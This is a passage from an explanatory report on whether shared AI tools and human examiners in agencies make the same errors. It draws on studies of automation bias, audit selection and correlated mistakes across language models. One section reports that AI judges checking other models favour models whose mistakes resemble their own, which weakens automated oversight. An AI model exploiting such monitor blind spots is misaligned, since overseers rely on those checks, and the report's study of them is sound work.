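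The IRS case is a strong example for defenders of shared tools, but it also gives their critics some support. Elzayn and colleagues found a similar racial disparity in audits for other years between 2010 and 2018, so the problem had lasted a long time. Finding its cause took unusual access to confidential data and a large set of random audits. According to SIEPR's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, most of the disparity was in audits by post, which a database can trigger by flagging a possible problem. The IRS has promised to re-evaluate the mechanisms that caused the disparity, but Bloomberg Law's *IRS Racial Audit Disparities Need Accountability to Be Resolved* argues that the agency should publish its algorithms so that outsiders can check the repair. Moreover, Elzayn and colleagues studied whom the IRS chose to audit, and those choices are easier to trace to software than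 the conclusions an examiner reaches after reading an AI summary.

Researchers can look for unfair patterns in human decisions too. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) offers one method for both, which checks whether similarly qualified people from different groups get different results. But nobody can rerun an inspector's past decision with one fact about the plant changed.

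An agency keeps that advantage when the tool is a language model, but it loses others. Kleinberg and colleagues were writing about algorithms that learn from known data to predict a defined outcome. An agency that rents a general model usually can't inspect its training data, and the model has no single objective, such as "unpaid tax", to question. But the agency can still submit the same complaint file many times, changing only the company's name or the order of the pages, and compare the summaries.

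### Combining many judgements in one tool

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms can perform better than a single one of the same quality. They reply that someone could combine those algorithms into a single, better tool, called an ensemble.

They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 job candidates. Each candidate's true quality came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate of it contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The simulation compared three systems:

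- In ordinary monoculture, all the firms used the same estimate of each candidate.
- In polyculture, each firm had its own independent estimate.
- In ensemble monoculture, all the firms used the average of the estimates from the polyculture.

In one version, firms took turns hiring one candidate each. In another, each firm had ten jobs and candidates had their own preferences among firms. Over 1,000 runs, the ensemble hired the best people in both versions. Polyculture did nearly as well, and ordinary monoculture did somewhat worse than polyculture.

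Averaging explains the result. Under the ensemble, every firm benefits from the average of ten independent estimates, which has an error of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. In the polyculture, each firm sees only its own estimate, which has an error of 0.5.

For an agency, this suggests combining several tools, or several examiners' scores, instead of choosing between one tool and many people. But the gain depends on their errors being independent, and tools from different suppliers may share errors. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that ensembles are always practical, because combining the views of every hiring manager would mean asking them all, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. The difficulty is worse for agencies, because examiners who defer to a tool stop making the independent judgements that an ensemble needs.

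### What hiring has and inspection lacks

Some of Hedden and Raghavan's points depend on competition. If every other firm uses the same algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the algorithm underrates. Firms that can seek independent information will do so when it is profitable, which limits the damage.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* proves that when each firm picks the advice that suits it best, the firms together hire people worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof considers the people the firms would have hired under that arrangement. If at least half of their value lies in people whom earlier firms have already taken, the firms have hired people worth that half anyway. Otherwise, more than half lies in people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. The firms could expect at least that much if each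 switched to the advice it would have used under the best arrangement. No firm can gain by switching, so they must already be doing that well.

The guarantee requires that, for any two candidates, the advice is at least as likely to rank them correctly as wrongly. If bias makes the correct order only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the best arrangement could be better by a factor of up to

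1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

With no bias, δ is 0 and the factor is 2. If the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, δ is 0.5 and the factor rises to 5. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A tool that regularly rates one kind of dangerous plant as safer than a clean one has this bias, so the guarantee is weakest for the systematic errors that critics worry about.

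An inspection agency also has no rival that profits from spotting what it missed. An inspector who spends an extra afternoon checking a low-risk rating may find something important, but she doesn't win business from a colleague who trusted the rating. More often she finds nothing and falls behind. Her agency would have to reward such checks, whereas firms that compete for staff already have a reason to make them.

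Hedden and Raghavan's answer to the worry about exclusion also depends on the job market. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. For example, if two firms rank three candidates at random, any given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 pairs of separate rankings, or one third either way.

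Something similar applies when an agency can carry out only a fixed number of inspections, since a shared risk list changes which plants get a visit but not how many. It does not apply to benefit claims that caseworkers judge against a fixed standard, because wrongly rejecting one claimant does not free a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan agree that when the threshold for acceptance is fixed, people have a better chance if different algorithms judge them. A claimant whose appeal goes to a reviewer who sees the same AI output therefore still has a reason to complain.

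### What a shared tool never looks at

Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection is that a shared algorithm explores too little. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing her to anyone, and then nobody learns how good she is.

They study this with a bandit problem, in which people arrive one at a time and choose between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each person picks the machine with the better record so far, and nobody experiments for the benefit of those who come later. Under monoculture, everyone sees all the earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus a few initial results that everyone shares. They ask whether an observer who saw all the results could tell which machine is better.

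In simulations with 1,000 people, the shared system failed more often, and adding more separate groups reduced the failures. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that polyculture does better over a long enough period, whatever the machines' true chances. If the better machine has an unlucky start, a group may abandon it forever. Suppose that, given the initial results, the chance of this is 30%. A single shared system fails 30% of the time in the long run, while three separate groups all abandon the better machine only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If even one group stays with it while another stays with the worse machine, the observer eventually has plenty of results from both.

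Hiring forces some exploration, because two firms can't employ the same person. But polyculture did better than ordinary monoculture in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. An ensemble that pooled everyone's initial information made much better hires than either, and identified the best candidates about as well as polyculture did. Hedden and Raghavan add that large platforms deliberately experiment, and that a shared system can learn enough if some users ignore its recommendations. Examiners who don't always follow the tool could help an agency's system learn in the same way.

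An agency that inspects only the sites with the highest risk scores has the same problem, because it learns nothing about the rest. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to study this problem in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. They treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers and tested different rules for choosing whom to audit. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised a lot of revenue but gave a substantially biased estimate of how much taxpayers overall underpay. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias.

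Henderson and colleagues also designed a rule that removes the bias in principle. It sorts returns into groups by predicted risk and draws more audits from the riskier groups, but gives every return a known chance of selection. Each audited return is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance, so a return with a 1% chance stands for 100 returns. The method raised about as much money as the alternatives, although its estimates varied more from sample to sample.

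The IRS already has some protection, because it trains a major risk model on random audits rather than on the audits the model selects. But the number of random audits, about 15,000 a year, has been falling, and the agency is under pressure to cut it further. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. Without them, though, the researchers who traced the racial disparity would have had no ground truth.

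## Do examiners accept the same wrong outputs?

The argument against shared tools depends on examiners often following the tool when it is wrong, and doing so on the same cases. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a faulty aid automation bias, and they have studied for decades how often it occurs. Few experiments measure whether different people accept the same wrong outputs, though this matters just as much to an institution with several layers of review.

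In a test in *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The 44% figure alone doesn't show whether different experts miss the same errors. If each expert independently has a 44% chance of catching any given error, about 18% of the errors (0.56³) would get past three experts. If instead 44% of the errors are obvious to everyone and nobody can see the rest, 56% would get past any number of experts.

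The experts in this study could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's, and they seem to have changed them in the same way at least some of the time. Where the AI was right, they revised ratings on only 19% of the items, but the published counts imply that they changed about nine in ten of their ratings on those items. By the same counts, however, they moved only about 11 of 312 ratings in the wrong direction after seeing a planted error. An expert who doesn't object to a wrong output hasn't necessarily adopted it, but an agency that treats silence as agreement will record the output as accepted either way.

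### Harsh and lenient errors

Examiners may also correct one kind of error more readily than another. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list that marked its five answers right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the grade, and told the others that an AI system had. The grade was always three points off. It was too harsh when four answers were right and the exercise deserved 8, and too lenient when only one was right and it deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far these were from the deserved grade.

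| Version | Deserved grade | Average distance from it, "colleague" label | Average distance from it, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the distance in the harsh version was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label. The small difference in the lenient version could easily be due to chance.

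Teachers who thought the AI grader was capable were more likely to leave its harsh grade unchanged. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers did not see a lenient grade as a sign of competence. But they answered the questions about the AI's ability after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

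The label explains only a small part of the teachers' deference. Even when they believed a colleague had given the harsh grade, their own grades were off by nearly half of the original three-point error on average, although the list made the deserved grade easy to work out. People who read a grade before they form a view tend to stay near it, whoever gave it. A supervisor who reads an examiner's finding is influenced in the same way, and would be even if the agency got rid of the tool.

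The label's effect also varied among teachers. Its effect on harsh grades was clear among those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and close to zero among those who were older, less qualified or less confident. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences are uncertain. If they are real, a mixed workforce has some protection, because the rest of the staff may not accept a wrong output that younger staff accept. An agency that picks its keenest users of technology for an AI-assisted unit would lose that protection.

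### How one-sided correction creates skew

If examiners correct one kind of error more often than another, they can give an agency a systematic error that its tool did not have. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 clean plants and wrongly clears 100 plants with violations. It still reports the right total number of plants with violations, because the errors cancel out.

Suppose examiners now check the outputs. They have to find and describe a violation before they can act on a flag, so they catch 60 of the 100 false flags. A clean result requires no such work, and they catch only 20 of the 100 missed violations. The agency is left with 40 false charges and 80 missed violations. Wrong findings have fallen from 200 to 120, which would look like a success to anyone who judged the examiners by how many errors they corrected. But the agency's count of violations, which was correct before the examiners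 checked, is now 40 too low.

Goulas and colleagues' averages suggest that grades could end up too high overall even under the AI label, because teachers left more of the lenient errors in place under both labels. If a grader made harsh and lenient errors of this size equally often, and the remaining distances all lay in the direction of the original error, the final grades would be about 0.3 points too high on average under the colleague label and 0.1 points too high under the AI label. The AI label led teachers to treat the two kinds of error more evenly only because it made them worse at correcting harsh grades.

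The direction of the skew probably depends on the profession. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. In violent crime cases, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. Colleagues in one agency usually share a sense of which mistake is worse, from training or past scandals, so they may correct errors in the same direction even if they disagree about many individual cases.

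Whether officials defer can also depend on whom the advice concerns. In experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In one experiment, however, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants who took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

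Selective deference could do a lot of harm even when the follow rate is low. If caseworkers reject most of a tool's wrong outputs but accept those that fit a common stereotype, the accepted errors will fall on the same group of claimants. The overall follow rate could then be only 10% even though caseworkers accept nearly all the wrong outputs about that group.

### Measuring shared error directly

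The most direct evidence on shared error comes from a teaching hospital in China. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 336 medical trainees, who were novices at the task, to judge from CT scans whether lung growths were cancerous. After a lecture and a short workshop, each trainee judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers knew the correct answers from tissue samples or three years of follow-up. The AI judged 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

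The researchers randomly divided the trainees into four groups of 84, which had the AI's help during the workshop, during the task, during both or not at all. They then measured shared error in two ways. For their common-error index, they took each mistake a trainee made, counted how many others in the group had made the same mistake, and averaged the counts. They also calculated how accurate three-person majority votes would be, and subtracted this from the accuracy the same people would achieve if their errors were independent to get the loss from dependence.

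| AI help | Accuracy of one trainee | Common-error index | Accuracy of three-person votes | Loss from dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| Task only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

Trainees who all saw the same AI output for each scan shared fewer errors than trainees who worked without it, contrary to what critics of shared tools would have expected.

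Part of the fall in the index is automatic, because an error has fewer chances to coincide with another when errors are rarer. It is possible to allow for this. In the group without AI, an index of 47.1 means that on average 57% of the other 83 trainees repeated a given mistake. Unrelated errors would have produced only 32%, the group's error rate. The error correlation is approximately

(share who repeat the mistake − error rate) / (1 − error rate) = (0.57 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.36

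Trainees who had the AI during the task had an error rate of 24.5%, and when one of them made a mistake, 31% of the others made the same one. The same formula gives about 0.09, so their errors became less alike as well as rarer.

The 0.36 figure for unaided trainees also bears on the defenders' argument that human examiners already share errors. In the earlier calculation, three layers of unaided examiners lost their advantage over aided ones when the correlation between their errors rose above about 0.18. The trainees' figure is about twice that. But they were beginners who had just had the same lecture and watched workshop videos by the same instructor, so they had unusually little chance to develop their own habits. Experienced examiners may differ much more.

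### More missed cancers

With AI help during the task, the trainees were more accurate overall but missed more cancers. The share of cancers they detected fell by 8.3 percentage points, from about 79% to 71%, so the average trainee missed about 4.4 of the 15 cancers, compared with 3.2 without the AI. Accuracy still rose because they raised far fewer false alarms. The averages imply that a trainee wrongly saw cancer in about 3 of the 15 healthy scans with the AI, compared with about 6.5 without it.

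Cancer was present in 15 of the 30 scans. Unaided trainees diagnosed it about 18 times, and aided trainees between 13 and 14 times. An inspection agency with the same pattern would make fewer false charges but miss more violations, even as its overall accuracy rose. Trainees who had the AI in both the workshop and the task did not lose the ability to detect cancer, so the problem may be avoidable.

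It is tempting to blame the missed cancers on deference, but the results on the AI's wrong answers do not clearly support that. On the five scans that the AI got wrong, trainees who had it only during the task departed from its answer about two thirds of the time. The remaining third includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway. If unaided trainees would have misjudged these five scans 32% of the time, like the rest, the AI misled almost nobody. If the five were easy scans that they would have misjudged only 10% of the time, a follow rate of 26% would explain the result:

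0.26 + 0.74 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33

Both possible follow rates are below 37%, the rate at which the tool in the earlier three-layer example stopped helping the agency. But five scans are a very small sample, and a tool can fail in many other ways.

A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, tested what happens when people lose the tool. One group had the AI's help for the first 15 scans but not the last 15. On the last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had the AI, and their loss from dependence was 2.6 points instead of 5.2. They apparently learned from the AI without learning to make its mistakes.

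By contrast, trainees who saw the AI only in their workshop became more accurate in both experiments, but their loss from dependence rose slightly compared with trainees who had no AI. He et al. conclude that AI in training can make people reason more alike. The evidence is mixed, since the common-error index fell a little in the same groups. If they are right, examiners at an agency could share an error even after they stop using the tool.

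These conditions favoured independent thought. Every trainee could see the whole scan beside the AI's estimate, knew that the AI was sometimes wrong and could win money for a good result. The trainees also never met as committees; the researchers combined their votes afterwards. An investigator who reads an AI summary of a long complaint file doesn't see the original material unless she opens the file.

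The evidence from more experienced people is similar but less complete. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 medical professionals, from students to specialists, to find dividing cells in images of brain tumours, first alone and later with AI. When they combined three people's AI-assisted answers by majority vote, the share of marked cells that really were dividing rose from 82% to 90%. Voting can't remove a false mark that all three people accept, so many of the false marks must have been individual errors.

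Voting helped much less with overlooked cells. One person with AI found about 82% of the dividing cells, and a vote of three found 84%. If each person's misses had been independent of the others', the vote would have found about 91%. This may be partly because some cells are hard for everyone to see, with or without AI. Still, it suggests that a second and third examiner are better at rejecting cells a colleague wrongly marked as dividing than at finding those the colleague missed.

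### When a second person adds nothing

An older experiment found no benefit from a second person (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Automation bias and errors*, 2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Students carried out simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

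The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people who worked alone. If partners had noticed events independently of each other, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

The aid itself was responsible for most of the missed events. In a related experiment with 80 students, those who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Both partners in a pair have the same aid, so when it gives no alert, neither has a reason to look at the gauge. The pairs were also handicapped because the co-pilot had multiplication problems to solve and only the pilot could press the buttons. A second reviewer with a backlog of her own files is similarly handicapped, unlike one who has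 time to reread the evidence.

Skitka and her colleagues also tried three kinds of training. Students who learned about both ways of over-relying on the aid followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training did not help them notice events the aid had missed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias in medical decisions. Warnings are easy to give and seem worth giving. But if they work like the training in the flight experiment, examiners will reject more false flags without finding more missed violations, and this one-sided correction will create skew.

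People can also share an error without trusting the machine's judgement. Police forces use software that searches fingerprint databases and ranks the likeliest matches. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) put thousands of these lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the true match appeared. Examiners' wrong decisions more often involved prints near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The scores displayed with the matching prints made no difference. The order seems to have affected which prints the examiners took seriously, and it could influence a colleague checking their work from the same list in the same way.

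A consistently biased tool can lead people to make errors on the same cases. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023), the experiment that Stein cited, addressed this concern and found that biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that 457 hospital clinicians made diagnoses for patients with breathing failure and were right about 73% of the time without AI. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw images showing that a model had relied on irrelevant features of the X-ray, but this did not help.

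The drop means that, on net, the clinicians got about one more diagnosis in nine wrong, so the bad advice did not spoil most of their diagnoses. But the new errors would have been concentrated among the patients the model was biased about. The researchers measured the clinicians' accuracy but not how often two of them made the same mistake.

### Officials at work

Results from students and volunteers may exaggerate how much professionals defer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with others that did not. Many of the experiments that found bias used online workers who knew little about the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their own jobs found much weaker bias or none.

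De-Arteaga and colleagues had an unusual chance to study officials at work when a government tool malfunctioned. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced software that uses government records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If workers decide not to investigate one of the highest-risk cases, they need a supervisor's approval. A technical fault made the software read some records as zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been.

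Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could not see the correct score, but they knew what the caller had said and could consult the family's records. The fault affected the whole hotline, which is the kind of shared error critics fear, yet staff corrected some of it without knowing about it. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, though, so we can learn little from this case about how staff would cope with a large error. The county also expected workers to weigh things besides the score, which made it easier to disagree with the tool.

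For *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow interviewed frontline public officials who use algorithms to help them make decisions. Most often, they reported combining the tool's advice with their own judgement. Some said they ignored the tool, and few said they simply deferred to it. This fits the Allegheny results, but interviews are weak evidence of how often officials defer, because a person who misses something the tool omitted does not know that she has deferred.

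None of these studies covers an inspector or a caseworker who relies on a language model's summary, so any conclusion about Elsa and similar tools is an inference from other kinds of work. Access to good evidence can't fully explain why some people resist wrong outputs, because the students in the flight experiment had gauges that were always right and still followed more than half of the wrong instructions. The difference may be that hotline workers learn what the caller said as a normal part of the job, while the students had to turn away from a demanding task to check a gauge.

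The effort of disagreeing matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. Examiners' views of AI differ, which should preserve some disagreement. But if the agency's software makes them all fill in an extra form to override the tool, they all have the same reason to accept its output.

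Examiners are therefore likely to defer most uniformly when the tool leaves something out, when checking means extra work for everyone, or when a wrong output fits what the profession already believes. Their deference should vary more when they see the evidence themselves and must reach their own decision. A food inspector who walks through a plant can see a cracked seal regardless of what is in the AI summary, and her colleagues would probably see it too. She is much less likely to discover that the summary omitted a complaint about a product made on another day.

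## Do AI tools from different suppliers make the same errors?

An agency worried about that omitted complaint could give its examiners different tools. If the inspector reads one supplier's summary and her supervisor reads another's, the supervisor could still learn of the complaint, unless the second tool omits it too. Researchers have compared hundreds of language models and found that their mistakes coincide far more often than they would by chance, but researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models and how much from the questions.

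### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The data cover 349 models and about 12,000 questions from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models and about 14,000 questions from Stanford's public leaderboard, Helm. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

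On Helm, whether two models came from the same supplier mattered much less than how accurate they were. Other things being equal, two models from the same company shared a wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared a wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. Having the same company added about 7 points and having the same basic architecture added another 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

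Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An agency that bought both and compared their answers would rarely catch an error when both were wrong.

This measure shows how often two models' errors match when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two wrong outputs always match for a yes-or-no finding, so matching matters more for summaries, which can be wrong in many ways. If two tools misstate the same complaint in different ways, the supervisor at least has a reason to open the file.

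A third test used a task more like examiners' work. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then compared a sample of the models' ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But such ratings are subjective, and any mistake in a human rating counts as an error by both models, which raises the correlation.

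Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two tools each give the right finding for 90% of plants. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate tools that give yes-or-no findings, this equals the correlation between their errors. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

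Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are.

More similar mistakes need not mean more joint mistakes, because accurate models make fewer mistakes to begin with. If two tools each have an error rate e and their error correlation is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

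e² + ρe(1 − e)

A second supplier's tool adds less to the first if tools become more accurate while their errors become more correlated. Suppose that two older tools are each wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, and two newer tools are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.8. The agency should prefer the newer pair, because both tools are wrong in only 4% of cases, compared with about 15% for the older pair. But when the first tool is wrong, the second is right only about a fifth of the time in the newer pair, compared with about half the time in the older pair.

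An agency shouldn't choose a poor second tool just because it is different, though. In a job market that Kim and colleagues simulated from their résumé ratings, firms using language models hired the best people when each had a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Today's are much more accurate, and if the trend has continued, their remaining mistakes are more alike.

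### When one AI tool checks another

An agency could also use the second tool to check the first tool's output automatically, instead of giving it to a supervisor. Shared errors are a particular problem for this kind of check, because a model that marks another model's answers without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked some right answers as wrong.

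Goel and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose a judge from another company. Nine AI judges marked 39 models' written answers to thousands of questions, relying only on what the judges had learned in training. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of this was fair, since the similar models were often more accurate. But after the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

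In one example, a large Qwen model used as a judge marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An agency that relied on this judge to choose between the two would have picked the less accurate one.

Checking a summary may be easier than marking an exam from memory, because the checking tool can compare the summary with the complaint file, which should help it notice a missing complaint. The comparison helps less if both tools misread the same handwriting or treat the same kind of complaint as unimportant.

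### Three companies' forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from three companies on questions that call for judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The answers were already known, so Spiro could calculate each model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, a forecast of 70% for something that didn't happen has an error of +0.7.

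The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the errors of the other two pairs of models had correlations of about 0.75, for an average of 0.77. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that the answer would be yes. They may have learned some of the outcomes in training, but when Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely, the average correlation was 0.78.

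The formula for the effective number of independent examiners also works for tools. Three tools with an error correlation of 0.77 count as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent sources. Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models, so a fourth or a tenth supplier would hardly help. Combining the three into one tool by averaging their forecasts would reduce the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were unrelated.

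Suppose each layer in the three-layer example now uses a tool from a different supplier. Each examiner still follows her tool 90% of the time, and each tool still misses 5% of violations. Suppose also that for a certain share of violations the three tools either all succeed or all fail, and for the rest they succeed or fail independently. The first share is then the error correlation between any two tools.

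| Error correlation between the tools | Violations all three layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 0.77 | 3.0% |
| 1 (one shared tool) | 3.9% |

Three unaided layers miss 0.8% if their misses are unrelated. The agency would need tools whose errors have a correlation of about 0.2 to match that rate. At a correlation of 0.77, adding two suppliers prevents only about a quarter of the misses that would occur with one shared tool.

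That row may be too pessimistic, because part of Spiro's correlation comes from how he defines an error. Suppose two forecasters, working separately, both correctly give an event a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, both have an error of −0.7, although neither made a mistake. Two tools that search the same records for a violation don't share this source of error, because the violation is either there or not. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that chance outcomes don't explain all of the correlation he found, but those figures come from earlier research that didn't use the same questions.

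Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and checked whether the Metaculus community's forecasts had moved towards the models'. They had, but they had also moved towards the right answers, as forecasts usually do when more information arrives. Once Spiro allowed for this, he could not distinguish the models' influence from zero.

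However, the test had low statistical power. If the true effect was as large as Spiro's estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. He estimates that about 500 questions would be enough. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer, while a caseworker with a long queue of files may have more.

Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. If people had absorbed the models' biases, the two patterns should have become more alike after ChatGPT appeared, but their correlation fell from 0.87 to −0.28. This could easily be chance, since there were only five topics and 60 later questions.

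The early match is also uncertain, but it suggests that the models learned some of their biases from what people had written. If so, tools from every supplier may share blind spots with the examiners who use them. That would weaken one argument for a shared tool, that it catches violations people find hard to see.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The data come from pymetrics, which screens job applicants by having them play online games. Pymetrics trained its models on the game results of each client's own employees, so most employers had different models from the same supplier.

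Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation every time, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The models gave negative recommendations on about 42% of applications overall, so if the decisions had been unrelated, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using the rejection rate for each position, and also found that more people were rejected every time than chance would produce.

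They then analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants rejected every time was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive effect of having one supplier assess everyone. But the earlier researchers had designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and some of the people pymetrics always rejected may have been unsuitable for every job they tried. The data show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but without an independent measure of applicants' quality, they don't show whether the models repeatedly made the same mistake. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, acknowledged in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*,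 that the study has no causal evidence.

One likely cause of the overlap is that Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other employers, so someone who played badly on one afternoon carried those results into every application. An inspection agency could create the same problem by buying two tools and connecting both to one data platform such as HALO, because neither tool could find a complaint that never reached the platform.

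The models were far from identical, though. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. When they simulated people applying to a realistic range of jobs, an applicant needed about 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one positive recommendation. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

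### Similar tools or hard questions?

All these studies, as well as Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or multiplicity* (2025), compare the models' actual agreement with the agreement that independent models would show. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that researchers have to choose what "independent" means, and that this choice can decide the result. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

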